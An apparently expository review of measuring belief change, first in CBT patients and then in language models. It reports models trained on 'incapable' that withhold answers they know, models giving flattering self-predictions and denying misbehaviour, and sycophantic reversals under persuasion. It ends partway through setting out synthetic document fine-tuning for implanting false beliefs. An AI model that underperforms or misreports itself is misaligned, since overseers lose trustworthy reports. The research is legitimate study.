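Psychologists who treat phobias have made such checks since the 1960s. In a behavioural approach test, someone afraid of snakes enters a room with a caged snake and attempts a fixed series of steps, from walking towards the cage to holding the animal. The score is the last step they complete. Lang and Lazovik used a test like this in *Experimental Desensitization of a Phobia* (1963) to compare treated students with untreated ones.

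A behavioural test reveals more about a belief if the person rates the belief before, during and after the test. Suppose a woman thinks that a spider will run up her arm and bite her. She puts the chance at 20% in the corridor, but at 80% when her hand is over the open jar, and she pulls back. The first answer may have been honest, but the second matches what she did. If she then lets the spider walk on her hand and afterwards puts the chance at 5%, the test itself has probably changed the belief, so a trial needs a control group that takes the same test equally often.

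In *Cognitive Processes Mediating Behavioral Change* (1977), Bandura, Adams and Beyer asked adults with a severe fear of snakes which steps of a snake-handling test they thought they could manage, then gave them the test. After treatment, these ratings closely predicted which steps each person would complete, even with a snake that looked different from the one used in treatment. The unfamiliar snake makes rehearsal a less likely explanation. But the ratings only covered what people thought they could do, and someone may become sure they can hold a snake while still thinking it might bite them.

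Behaviour is open to demand effects too. Miller and Bernstein found in 1972 that people who feared enclosed spaces stayed in a small chamber much longer when told to stay however anxious they felt than when they were free to leave at any time. The instruction is unlikely to have changed what they believed about small rooms.

People with panic disorder fear bodily sensations, so experimenters induce those sensations. Sanderson, Rapee and Barlow (1989) had 20 patients breathe air with extra carbon dioxide, which causes breathlessness and a racing heart. They told the patients that a dial would reduce the gas whenever a light was on. The dial did nothing, and the light came on for only half of them. Eight of the ten patients without the light reported a panic attack, compared with two of the ten with it. Everyone breathed the same gas, so a belief about control seems to have made the difference.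 A patient who no longer mistakes a racing heart for a heart attack should likewise get through the test more calmly. This measure still relies on her reporting whether she panicked, so it helps to record whether she also sat down or asked to stop.

### Fatigue and activity monitors

In CBT for chronic fatigue syndrome, therapists try to change beliefs such as "exertion will make me worse", and patients gradually increase their activity. A patient who loses that belief might move more. Researchers check this with an actigraph or actometer, a motion sensor that the patient wears for days at a time.

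*How does cognitive behaviour therapy reduce fatigue* (Wiborg, Knoop and colleagues, 2010) reanalysed three randomised trials in which patients had worn such a sensor before and after CBT or a control period. CBT reduced the fatigue patients reported but did not change their measured activity, and changes in activity were unrelated to changes in fatigue. On average, activity accounted for about 1% of the treatment effect, and this indirect effect was not significant in any of the three trials.

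Critics take this to mean that the therapy changed what patients reported but not how well they functioned. Tom Kindlon, a volunteer for the Irish ME/CFS Association, argues this in a reader's letter to The BMJ, *Actometer data from the trial has been released* (2011). He also cites an American study of CBT by Friedberg and Sohl, in which patients' average rating of their physical functioning rose from 49 to 58 and their fatigue score fell from 5.9 to 5.2. But their activity counts fell by 9%, a small change given how widely patients differed. Kindlon also quotes Dutch researchers who had warned in 1997 that activity questionnaires record patients' views of their own activity, and that their ideas about illness may bias those views. An improved score may then show only that patients see their illness differently.

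That is a serious objection to a claim that CBT reduces disability, but a much weaker one to the claim that CBT changed a belief, since a new view of one's illness is a changed belief. However, patients answering out of politeness would produce the same gap between questionnaire and monitor, and so would a response shift like those in the fatigue trials.

The researchers reply that increased activity was a means of changing patients' beliefs. In their account, patients do more for a while, discover that they can, and stop believing that they can't. The new belief then relieves the fatigue, even if their activity later returns to its old level. Wiborg and colleagues rule out only a "persistent" increase, and a monitor worn before and after treatment would miss a temporary one. The account is reasonable, but it needs support from monitoring during treatment.

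The best published figures for comparing the two kinds of measure come from *Potential mechanisms of the fatigue‐reducing effect of cognitive‐behavioral therapy in cancer survivors* (Müller, Wijayanto and colleagues, 2021), which pooled three trials with 250 patients. The table shows how much more each score changed with CBT than on the waiting list.

| Trial | Patients | Reported fatigue (scale 8–56) | Perceived problems with activity | Measured activity |
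|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrahams | 126 | −12.6 | −3.7 | +6.2 |
| Gielissen | 87 | −14.9 | −3.7 | +5.0 |
| Prinsen | 37 | −14.4 | −4.0 | +5.6 |

Measured activity rose slightly more with CBT in all three trials. The difference was 0.2 to 0.4 of a standard deviation, compared with 1.1 to 1.3 for fatigue, and some of the difference in activity may be due to chance. Measured activity did not mediate the effect on fatigue, but perceived problems with activity did, with the largest indirect effect of the ten variables tested (−3.94 points of fatigue, 95% confidence interval −6.51 to −2.09).

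This result would support the researchers' reply if the fall in perceived problems with activity came before the fall in fatigue. Müller and colleagues also ran a computer search through many possible causal arrangements of the same variables, and the best-supported one ran the other way, from less fatigue to fewer perceived problems with activity. People who feel less tired would naturally report less trouble being active. With two assessments six months apart, the order remains uncertain, and they suspect that the influence runs in both directions.

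### The dispute over the post-COVID trial

The same argument arose over a Dutch trial called ReCOVer. The trial randomly assigned 114 people with severe fatigue after COVID-19 to usual care or 17 weeks of CBT, which addressed "unhelpful beliefs about fatigue" among other things, according to I.M. Matters' *CBT improved severe fatigue after COVID-19, Dutch trial finds* (2023). Six months after treatment, the CBT group scored 8.4 points lower on fatigue. The review *Interventions for the management of long covid (post-covid condition)* rates the certainty of the evidence for this as moderate.

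Patients also wore activity monitors for two weeks before treatment and two weeks at the end, but the published article left these results out. David Tuller, a persistent critic of this research, quotes the investigators' later statement that the groups did not differ significantly in how much their activity increased. He argues that a therapist's sympathetic attention alone could produce a difference of this size on a questionnaire, and that researchers had a duty to report the one measure that might have shown this.

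Knoop (2024), an investigator on the trial, answers another of its critics in *Reactie op brief*. He writes that fatigue is a subjective experience that has no objective measure. He adds that the monitors served mainly to tailor the treatment, and that 81% of the participants were not especially inactive at the start.

Suppose CBT had raised the activity of the inactive 19% by a full standard deviation and left everyone else's unchanged. The group average would then have risen by 0.19 standard deviations. With 57 patients in each group, the standard error of the difference is also about 0.19, so the trial would usually have missed the effect, even though it was large for the inactive patients. Tuller replies that people who are already fairly active can still do more, or can relapse and do less, and that a monitor would record either change. He is right about that and about the reporting,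 but the null result is weak evidence about whether anybody's beliefs changed.

In a later analysis of the trial, *Which cognitive-behavioural factors play a role in the reduction of post-COVID-19 fatigue* (2025), Kuut, Knoop and colleagues again found that patients' own reports of their activity mediated the effect on fatigue, but measured activity did not. A weaker expectation that activity would have bad consequences was also a mediator. Heins, Knoop and colleagues had found much the same in patients with chronic fatigue syndrome in *The process of cognitive behaviour therapy for chronic fatigue syndrome* (2013). Kuut's thesis, *Cognitive behavioural therapy* (2026), also reports that more active patients with chronic fatigue syndrome benefited more. These patients presumably had the least need to become more active, which fits the idea that CBT does not work by raising activity.

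The monitor readings raise doubts about whether patients carried out the treatment. In a trial on fatigue after Q fever, a bacterial infection, patients were supposed to walk or cycle every day, doing a little more each time, whatever their symptoms. *Could Cognitive Behavioural Therapy Be an Effective Treatment for Long COVID* points out that 24 weeks of treatment produced no improvement on the actometer. Patients may have skipped the exercise, or done it and rested more for the rest of the day. A daily total can't distinguish between these explanations. It would be more informative to record a particular act that the belief discourages, such as going out on the morning after a tiring day.

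### Beliefs about sleep

Insomnia allows a better comparison because patients hold beliefs about their sleep, which instruments can record. Patients keep a diary of when they think they slept. Actigraphy estimates sleep from how little they move, and polysomnography records brain waves, eye movements and muscle tension overnight. Charles Morin's Dysfunctional Beliefs and Attitudes about Sleep scale covers beliefs such as needing eight hours of sleep to function the next day.

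Morin, Blais and Savard (2002) used all of these except actigraphy in *Are changes in beliefs and attitudes about sleep related to sleep improvements in the treatment of insomnia?* Older adults with insomnia received CBT, a sleeping drug, both, or a placebo. Beliefs about sleep improved more in the two groups that had CBT. The drug alone also helped people sleep, so better sleep cannot explain the whole difference in beliefs. In both the diaries and the overnight recordings, patients whose beliefs improved more also had larger gains in sleep efficiency, the share of time in bed spent asleep.

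That correlation is easy to overinterpret, because CBT for insomnia usually restricts time in bed, which can raise sleep efficiency by itself. A woman who sleeps for 5.5 of 8 hours in bed has a sleep efficiency of 69%. If she goes to bed two hours later and still sleeps for 5.5 hours, her sleep efficiency rises to 92%, although she sleeps no longer and may hold the same beliefs as before.

Sleep diaries also tend to show more improvement than recordings do. *The impact of cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia on objective sleep parameters* (Mitchell, Bisdounis and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the trials and found only weak evidence that recorded sleep gets better. This gap may not be a failure of the therapy, although the critics' reading of the fatigue trials would treat it as one. Many people with insomnia sleep longer than they think, and the belief "I hardly slept" is one of the things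 that keeps them worried.

Tang and Harvey (2006) targeted that belief in *Altering misperception of sleep in insomnia*. They had 48 people with insomnia wear an actigraph and keep a diary, then showed them how far the two disagreed. Some only heard about the discrepancy, while others worked it out from their own records. Afterwards both groups estimated their sleep more accurately. For this target, the intervention succeeds if the diary changes while the actigraph readings stay the same. Politeness could still explain some of the change, since the participants had just learned which way their estimates were wrong.

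### Implicit measures

Other researchers have tried to measure a belief without asking about it. In an Implicit Association Test, people sort words by pressing one of two keys as fast as possible. In one round, "me" words share a key with "failure" words, and in another they share it with "success" words. If people are quicker in the first round, the test scores them as associating themselves with failure. People can still slant the result, but doing so is harder than marking a different box on a questionnaire.

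An implicit score is useful for judging therapy only if something else changes along with it. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher et al., 2019) examined this by combining 492 studies with 87,418 participants. Procedures could shift implicit scores, usually by less than 0.3 standard deviations. They shifted questionnaire answers less, and behaviour hardly at all. Changes in implicit scores did not mediate changes in questionnaire answers or behaviour.

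Most of these studies used a single short session, and few resembled therapy. Teachman, Marker and Smith-Janik (2008) found more encouraging results in 43 patients tested every three weeks during CBT for panic disorder. The patients' implicit associations with panic weakened, and this change predicted improvement in their symptoms. The study was small and had no comparison treatment, so it does not outweigh the meta-analysis, but it suggests that the conclusion may differ for long treatments and strong fears.

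Implicit tests also have a problem that better data would not solve. "I am a failure" and "I am not a failure" connect the same two ideas. A man who has had the first thought every day for twenty years may still connect them quickly after he has stopped believing it, so his implicit score may stay the same even though his belief has changed. A score may also change only because someone has practised a new pairing.

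### Testing beliefs in a sad mood

Mood provocation tests whether a depressed patient's beliefs have only become dormant. Investigators wait until he has recovered, give him the Dysfunctional Attitude Scale (DAS), make him sad for a few minutes, and then give him a parallel form of the scale. They call the rise in his score cognitive reactivity.

In *Cognitive Reactivity to Sad Mood Provocation and the Prediction of Depressive Relapse* (2006), Segal and colleagues did this with 99 patients who had recovered from depression after CBT or antidepressants. The patients listened to sad music while recalling a sad time in their lives. The antidepressant group showed more reactivity than the CBT group. Over the next 18 months, patients whose scores had risen by at least 8 points relapsed sooner, whichever treatment they had received.

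So two groups who both looked well could still differ once they were sad, which an ordinary questionnaire at the end of treatment would not have shown. This is some of the better evidence that CBT changes beliefs in a way that medication does not. But the comparison includes only people who recovered, and different kinds of patient may recover on each treatment, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups are alike. CBT patients have also practised disputing statements like those on the DAS, and may be able to do so even when sad.

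An 8-point rise is also small compared with the measurement error in one person's score. Suppose DAS totals have a standard deviation of 30 and a reliability of 0.9. The standard error of each total is then 30 × √0.1, or about 9.5 points, and that of the difference between two totals is about 13.4. More than a quarter of patients whose attitudes had not changed would show a rise of 8 points or more by chance. Such errors would normally hide a link with relapse rather than create one, but they make the result hard to reproduce.

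Most attempts to replicate the link with relapse have failed. Jarrett and colleagues (2012) found that reactivity did not predict relapse in patients who had responded to cognitive therapy, although their DAS scores without any provocation did. Van Rijsbergen and colleagues (2013) followed recovered patients for five and a half years and found that relapse was predicted by how sad they became, not by how far their attitudes shifted.

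A trial by Kuyken and colleagues (2010) may explain some of the disagreement. It compared continued antidepressants with mindfulness-based cognitive therapy, which teaches people to notice thoughts without acting on them. Greater reactivity predicted a worse outcome in the medication group but not in the mindfulness group. If this result holds up, an old belief can return with a low mood but do less harm to someone who has learned to let it pass.

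### When answers and behaviour disagree

A patient who says he has lost a belief and still behaves as he did before may be misreporting, but behaviour also has causes other than belief. Patients with chronic fatigue syndrome in *Activity Patterns in Response to Symptoms* reported resting more when their fatigue and pain were worse. A patient may stay at home because he is in pain, without believing that walking would harm him. He may also go out while still believing it, if he has to collect his child from school.

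The two measures may also measure different things. Kindlon himself cites a Dutch study of 277 patients with chronic fatigue syndrome, in which the least active quarter reported no more fatigue than the rest. Fatigue and activity were therefore only weakly related before treatment, and a treatment could well change one without the other.

Then there is unreliability. A task is reliable if it puts people in much the same order when they take it twice. Provided that the errors in the two measures are unrelated, random error reduces the correlation between them in a predictable way:

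observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of questionnaire × reliability of task)

| Reliability of questionnaire | Reliability of task | Observed if the true correlation is 0.5 | Observed if the true correlation is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.42 |

Low figures like those are common. In *The reliability paradox*, Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2018) had people repeat seven classic laboratory tasks and found reliabilities from 0 to 0.82. Part of the reason is that when nearly everyone shows the same effect on a task, there is little difference between people to measure.

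Changes are harder still to measure, because each contains the errors of two occasions. If scores are equally spread out before and after,

reliability of change = (reliability − before–after correlation) / (1 − before–after correlation)

If a task has a reliability of 0.5 and a before–after correlation of 0.3, its change score has a reliability of (0.5 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3), or 0.29. For a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.9 and a before–after correlation of 0.6, the change score has a reliability of 0.75. The highest observable correlation between the two changes is √(0.29 × 0.75), or about 0.46. If the true correlation is 0.5, the observed one will be about 0.23, and a study would need about 145 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting it, compared with about 30 if both measures were perfectly reliable.

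Random measurement error could explain why changes in activity and fatigue were unrelated in Wiborg and colleagues' trials, but it doesn't readily explain why average activity didn't rise, because random errors cancel out in a group average.

If the man who used to think that failing at work made him a failure as a person volunteered for a task he might botch, that would be better evidence that his belief had changed if his therapist had not suggested it and he still rejected the old belief on the day the task went badly. The evidence would be stronger still if he had never discussed that kind of task in therapy, and if habits that stem from some other belief had not changed. A single brave act at his therapist's request would be much weaker evidence, since he could do that while still holding the belief.

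The evidence against belief change has to be just as specific. Suppose he still hides small mistakes from colleagues who have never minded them, and still turns down work he would enjoy and has time for. If several reliable measures like these stay the same over months while his questionnaire score falls, changed reporting or rehearsal becomes the better explanation. His answer may still be true if the only measure that stays the same is the step count from his wrist tracker.

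## Questionnaires given to language models before and after training

Testing whether training changed a language model's belief is easier in some ways than testing whether therapy changed a patient's. Researchers can keep a copy of the model from before training and put the same questions to both copies, neither of which remembers an earlier questionnaire. They can also train six copies of one model on six different beliefs, which no ethics committee would allow with patients. But because language models mostly produce text, their behaviour is much harder to separate from their questionnaire answers than a patient's step count is from a fatigue score.

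Wu and colleagues used these advantages in their study of ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models ranged in size from 1.7 billion to 70 billion parameters.

### Scoring a choice when the model writes nothing

The inventory has 12 situations at each of eight levels of Beck's model, from core beliefs and rules to coping, memory and explanations of events. The six replies to each situation express "worthless", "unlovable", "incapable" or their opposites, "worthy", "lovable" and "capable".

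The clinicians who matched replies to beliefs confused worth, connection and competence with one another in 19.6% of their judgments, but mistook a negative reply for its positive counterpart in under 1%. They mixed up "worthless" and "unlovable" most often. Among the 515 adults who took the Chinese short form, the number of negative replies had a reliability of 0.91 and correlated at 0.49 with loneliness. How often people chose a belief at one level correlated at 0.21 with how often they chose the same belief at another level, and at 0.14 with how often they chose a different belief of the same sign. The difference between the two correlations came almost entirely from the positive beliefs.

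A person taking the inventory ticks the reply most like them. For a model, Wu and colleagues calculated how probable each of the six replies was as the model's next utterance:

score = (1/*n*) · Σ log *p*(word *t*, given the situation, the question and the words before it)

Here *n* is the number of words (strictly, word pieces) in the reply, and the reply with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Dividing by *n* stops short replies from scoring higher merely because they are short. Suppose a model gives each word of a four-word reply a probability of 0.2, and each word of an eight-word reply a probability of 0.3. The short reply is more probable as a whole (0.0016 against 0.00007), but its average log probability is lower (−1.61 against −1.20), so the long reply counts as the choice.

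This method avoids random variation between generated answers, and nobody has to interpret what the model wrote. But a reply can rank above five others and still be one the model would rarely write unprompted.

### How far the choices moved

The training examples asked only for an immediate reaction to an event, which corresponds to automatic thoughts. Wu and colleagues excluded two other levels because the training material overlapped with them, which left five untrained levels with 60 situations. Before training, the models chose any given belief in an average of 16.7% of these situations, as they must with six options. After training, they chose the trained belief in 31 to 41%. The rise was 14.4 percentage points in the smallest model and 23.9 in the largest, and it was about as large at the untrained levels as at the trained one.

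If training had changed only the tone, each of the three beliefs with the trained sign would have received a third of the choices of that sign. The trained belief received 46 to 52% of those choices.

The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how much of the rise was general. After training, Llama-3.1-8B chose a reply of the trained sign in 76.9% of situations. If these choices were split evenly between three beliefs, each belief's share would be 25.6%, a rise of about 9 points. The trained belief's share actually rose by 23 points, so a general shift toward replies of the trained sign could explain a little under 40% of the rise. The same calculation gives similar results for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B.

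Training on "unlovable" raised choices of "unlovable" by 9.5 points and choices of "worthless" by 13.7. Either the training produced a belief closer to worthlessness, or the two beliefs are too hard to tell apart from the replies. The clinicians' mistakes make the second explanation plausible.

### Simpler explanations of the shift

Fine-tuning of any kind can change a model's answers, so Wu and colleagues also trained three of the models on emotionally neutral replies to the same events. This neutral training raised choices of "worthy" by 14 to 24 points, and training on "worthy" replies raised them by a further 5 to 17 points. Without this control, the apparent effect of "worthy" training would have included much that came from training a model to talk like an ordinary person.

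Repetition of the training text explains little of the gain. None of the 576 inventory replies appeared word for word in the training material. The third of replies most similar to that material gained 39 points, compared with 15 for the least similar third, but removing the closest matches changed the results by at most 2.2 points.

A model might also have picked up the belief from a few training sentences that nearly stated it. To check this, Wu and colleagues had two language models rate how easily one could infer the belief from each sentence, then trained Llama-3.1-8B separately on the easier and harder halves. The harder half produced a smaller shift (17.4 points, against 21.7 for the easier half), but this shift spread from the trained level to the others just as well.

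A change in topic is harder to rule out. Training on "incapable" made "incapable" replies more likely, but it also made "capable" replies more likely relative to other positive replies. Wu and colleagues see this as support for Beck's division of beliefs into worth, connection and competence. It could equally mean that the models had come to talk more about ability, whether having it or lacking it. In their statistical description of the changes, the extra gain was 0.36 for the trained belief and 0.17 for its opposite. If the change in topic raised both equally, it would account for nearly half of the trained belief's extra gain.

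The result that most weakens the case for belief change is that the trained model favoured "incapable" sentences almost as much after an irrelevant instruction as after the inventory's questions. Wu and colleagues scored the same replies after the instruction "Say something." and subtracted these scores from the inventory scores. In Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced the shift to 6.1 points and the trained belief's share of same-sign choices to 35.9%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance.

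The models did not choose a trained belief more often in situations from its own domain. This could reflect a core belief, since Beck describes core beliefs as global, but a man who believes he is incapable should still show it more when he faces a difficult exam than when a friend is late for dinner. A general preference for a certain kind of sentence, the model's version of a rehearsed response, explains the result at least as well.

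Wu and colleagues trained models on the same sentences presented as the model's own replies, as the thoughts of someone called Sam, as entries in the model's thought record, or as examples on a therapy worksheet. The models learned the text about equally well in each format, but in Llama-3.1-8B the shift was 22.0 points for its own replies, 16.5 for Sam's thoughts, 13.8 for the thought record and 11.2 for the worksheet. This is some evidence against mere exposure to the sentences as the explanation, since exposure should have produced more similar shifts. However, the model also answers the inventory with its own reply in a conversation, so the format that produced the largest shift was also the one most like the test.

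In training, the model spoke as an ordinary person talking with a counsellor. When Wu and colleagues instead gave it the usual instruction to be a helpful assistant, or no instruction, the shift was still 44 to 88% as large as in the training role.

### Behaviour outside the inventory

A model's preference for certain sentences predicts little about how it answers factual questions, so the behavioural tasks matter more than further versions of the inventory. Before running each task, Wu and colleagues specified which pair of opposite beliefs should affect it most. They compared models trained on the negative belief with models trained on its positive counterpart. The table shows six of the 17 measures, with differences in percentage points averaged over five sets of trained models. Three of the sets come from Llama-3.1-8B, so it has the most weight in the averages.

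| Behaviour | Pair predicted to matter most | Worth | Connection | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating a need | Worth | −12.1 | −4.3 | −4.9 |
| Answering "I don't know" | Competence | +3.3 | +2.7 | +10.1 |
| Stopping after hearing that an answer was wrong | Competence | +9.6 | +6.1 | +12.0 |
| Expecting negative treatment | Connection | +10.9 | +12.8 | +8.8 |
| Giving up on hard problems | Competence | +12.9 | +3.8 | +12.6 |
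| Accepting an unfavourable division | Worth | −10.0 | −7.3 | −22.3 |

The first two predictions clearly held in every set. Models trained on "worthless" were less likely to state a need of their own, such as rest or fair treatment. Models trained on "incapable" more often chose "I don't know" on questions they could answer. The gap was widest in Qwen3-8B, where the "incapable" version gave that option a probability of 20.3% and the "capable" version 3.6%.

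The "incapable" models may not account for the whole difference, because training a model to feel capable could make it less likely to admit ignorance. Comparing both with the untrained model would show how much each kind of training contributed.

The next two predictions succeeded only narrowly, and the last two failed. "Worthless" training made models give up on hard problems as much as "incapable" training did. Models trained on negative beliefs accepted bad deals less readily, the opposite of what was predicted, and the competence beliefs had the largest effect. Training on any kind of negative belief lowered stated confidence and trust but did not change conformity to a user's wrong answer. Two of the three pairs had one clear behavioural effect each, and most of the other effects look like a general shift.

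All of these tasks also compare the probabilities of ready-made responses. A useful follow-up would have the "incapable" models write freely and check whether they still withhold answers they are able to give.

### Do self-descriptions predict behaviour?

A questionnaire might be enough if a model's answers about itself generally matched its behaviour. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using two questionnaires written for people. One measures the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and the other measures self-regulation.

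After instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, six models described themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic than before. The questionnaires also worked better by the usual standards of psychological testing, because the models' answers varied less from run to run and the traits correlated with self-regulation much as they do in people.

But the questionnaire answers were only weakly related to behaviour. Twelve tuned models completed tasks on risk-taking, social bias, two aspects of honesty, and sycophancy, which is giving in to a user's opinion. Only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the same direction as in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. The largest models did somewhat better. Qwen3-235B matched the human direction in 82% of cases and was the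 only model clearly above chance.

Part of this analysis looks at one model at a time, which makes it a hard test to pass. The self-reports then differ only between system prompts, randomness settings and repeated runs. If these differences are mostly noise, they will not predict behaviour, even when the model's average self-description is accurate. Psychologists instead compare different people, whose traits do differ.

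Han and colleagues tested whether giving models personas changed their behavior as well as their questionnaire answers. When models were instructed to be agreeable, their self-reported agreeableness rose sharply but their sycophancy hardly changed. Instructions to be self-disciplined raised self-reported self-regulation but had no consistent effect on risk-taking. An investigator who used only the questionnaire would have concluded that both interventions worked.

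Wu and colleagues used a similar manipulation but got a different result. When they described the belief in the prompt instead of training it, they reproduced the behavioural effects in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. This may be because their tasks matched the instruction more closely. "I am incapable" bears fairly directly on whether to attempt a question. Han and colleagues measured sycophancy by whether a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma when someone disagreed, which an agreeable person need not do.

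Some researchers doubt that personality questionnaires measure anything in models comparable to what they measure in people. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Aren't Human*, compared models' answers with six defining characteristics of personality and concluded that the answers fully met none of them.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested more directly whether a model knows how it behaves. They measured 12 models on nine behavioural tests. In one test, a user disputed the model's correct answers to exam questions, and the researchers recorded how often the model gave in on each subject. They then asked the model to predict these rates. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual rates.

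| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Model asked about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Same, asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| Model asked about itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Same, asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models asked about themselves, with the exact test questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

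Showing the model the test questions made its predictions more accurate, but asking it about itself did not. Its answers fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own, which suggests that they came from general knowledge of AI assistants. The newest models in the study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, showed no clear improvement, though the uncertainty is large enough that a small one is possible. Asking about "you" made the answers more flattering. On tests where a high rate is harmful, predictions were about 15 points lower than when the same question was about AI agents in general.

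The comparison between "you" and "AI agents in general" is also a useful control for studies of training. Wu and colleagues made a similar comparison by rewriting the inventory's questions to be about Jordan, a person who never appeared in the training material. The models' choices about Jordan shifted about as much as their choices about themselves. Models trained on Sam's thoughts shifted only 2 to 4 points more for Sam, and models trained on their own replies shifted more for themselves by the same small margin. What the models learned therefore seems closer to "people are incapable" than to "I am incapable", and a patient with the more general belief would need a different therapy.

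### Training a model to describe itself

Training a model on records of its own behaviour might make its self-reports trustworthy. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models this way, and the models learned to predict how often they would answer yes to questions of a given kind. The researchers scored the predictions on how much more often a model endorses a behaviour when the endorsing answer is "yes" than when it is "no". This difference varies a good deal between models.

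Predictions improved in all four models, but training also changed the models' behaviour. Before training, Llama-3.3-70B's predictions correlated at 0.46 with its own behaviour. Afterwards they correlated at 0.93 with its new behaviour and at 0.74 with the old behaviour it had been trained to predict. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the behaviour moving towards the predictions. Qwen2.5-72B's predictions after training correlated more strongly with its old behaviour (0.95) than with its new behaviour (0.85), so they partly described the model as it was before training. Gemma-4-31B's behaviour hardly changed, and its predictions fitted the old and new behaviour equally well.

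Anyone who trains a model to describe itself differently should therefore measure its behaviour again after training. Comparing the new description with behaviour recorded before training can make the description look more or less accurate than it is.

The skill was also narrow. In a second experiment, models learned to predict features of their next response to a single prompt, such as its second word. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy at this rose from 46% to 74%, but its reports of how it tends to behave across situations barely improved (from 0.18 to 0.19).

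### Answers that change during a conversation

A model's answers can also change without training. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept the parameters fixed and changed only the text in the model's context. They asked models about moral dilemmas, safety questions or political issues, had them debate, read or do research, and then asked again. They also gave the models tasks in which choosing a tool or an action implied a position.

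After ten rounds of debate, GPT-5 reversed 54.7% of its stated positions and 40.6% of its actions. Claude-4-Sonnet reversed 24.9% of its stated positions but 40.0% of its actions. Reading political texts had smaller effects, though Gemini-2.5-Pro still changed 13.0% of its stated positions and 25.6% of its actions. The paper's abstract says that the two kinds of change align, while the main text more cautiously describes a "partial misalignment". Similar percentages would be weak evidence that stated positions guide actions, because a model could have changed its position on gun control and its action on abortion. The smallest figures also need to be compared with how often a model changes its answer when asked the same question twice, with no debate or reading in between.

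Stated positions changed within the first few rounds of persuasion, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on. A questionnaire given early could therefore suggest that the argument had changed only what the model said, even though its actions would change later.

The changes did not depend much on the facts in the texts. Geng and colleagues blacked out the sentences most relevant to each political question and gave the rest to Grok 4. With conservative texts, 83 to 90% of its answers still shifted, whether they had blacked out 10 sentences or 200. The model seems to have responded to the general outlook of the text rather than to evidence on each question, much as a better mood can change a patient's answers on topics that nobody discussed.

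A questionnaire used to test the effects of training can itself affect the model's answers. If all the questions go into one conversation, early answers can influence later ones. Wu and colleagues avoided this by presenting each situation separately.

### Choosing the format

A rating scale presents one statement at a time, so a model that has become gloomier can agree with every gloomy statement. In a forced choice between equally gloomy replies, that general tendency doesn't favour any of them. This may be why Wu and colleagues' inventory separated the beliefs better than established scales of self-esteem, loneliness and self-efficacy did. But they gave those scales to only two models, and the result depended on how they extracted the answers. When they used the probability of each rating, the matching scale changed most for one of the three pairs of beliefs in Qwen3-8B and for none in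 Llama-3.1-8B. When they used a likelihood-based scoring method, which they added later, the matching scale changed most for two of the three pairs in both models. Part of the apparent advantage of forced choice may therefore come from the scoring.

The question format does not always affect the results. *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026) examined how GPT-5.4, playing 50 characters in 500 situations, would handle emotions at work. Whether the model chose one of three strategies or rated each from 1 to 5, the relationships between strategy and personality were largely the same. For example, more conscientious characters expressed their genuine feelings less in both formats. But the study compared characters with one another and did not measure a change in one belief.

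When a model's answers change, the measured size of the change can depend on the question format. Geng and colleagues recorded GPT-5's position after one of five kinds of persuasion, both as a choice between two statements and as agreement on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Persuasion by | Choices reversed | Average move on the 0–100 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 72.7% | 29.4 |
| Empathy | 65.7% | 27.0 |
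| Cues from high-status groups | 64.4% | 31.4 |
| Social norms | 62.9% | 32.7 |
| Values | 60.8% | 35.6 |

Appeals to values reversed the fewest choices but produced the largest average move. A choice reverses only when the model's answer crosses the midpoint, so a move from 45 to 55 reverses the choice but a larger move from 95 to 55 does not. The differences between methods are small, so their order may partly be due to chance. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the five methods ranked in nearly the same order in both formats.

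Forced-choice questions can also be informative when a model would otherwise deny misbehaving. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, asking a model which of two situations would more often lead it to misbehave predicted its behaviour better than asking how often it would misbehave (0.22 against 0.04). The advantage disappeared once the model had seen the exact test questions.

The options still have to be equally attractive, or the model may choose the most attractive one. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) describes a format that matches statements on desirability, using ratings that two language models gave to 100 personality statements. In a test of training, it would be sensible to check the match on both the untrained model and one trained with neutral replies. Neutral training added 14 to 24 points to "worthy", so even carefully written options can be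 unevenly matched.

Forced choice also misses some changes, because one belief can gain only at the expense of the others. If training strengthened "worthless", "unlovable" and "incapable" equally, the inventory would show a more negative model, but no particular belief would stand out. If training weakened all six beliefs equally, the choices might not change. Measuring how strongly a model holds a belief, and not just which belief it favours, still requires a rating or a behavioural task.

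## Tests of how deeply a language model holds a trained belief

A trained belief about a plain fact is easier to test than "I am incapable", because anyone can work out its consequences. If cakes baked best at 450°F instead of 350°F, ovens would wear out sooner, commercial kitchens would need stricter rules against burns, and smart ovens would need a different default setting. Researchers can therefore train a model on the false temperature and then ask only about these consequences. A model that has only learned to repeat a sentence about cakes will do poorly on such questions.

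### How synthetic document fine-tuning works

Researchers first tried to change single facts by editing a model's parameters directly, for example by linking "the capital of France" to Rome instead of Paris. The edited models usually gave the new answer when asked for it outright, but they often failed on questions that depended on it, such as which river runs through the French capital.

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) gives the model a large amount of reading instead. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used a version with five steps, shown here for the baking temperature:

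1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which cakes bake at 450°F, with reasons and consequences.
2. Have a language model list kinds of document that might mention this, such as textbooks and news articles, then think of specific documents of each kind and write them.
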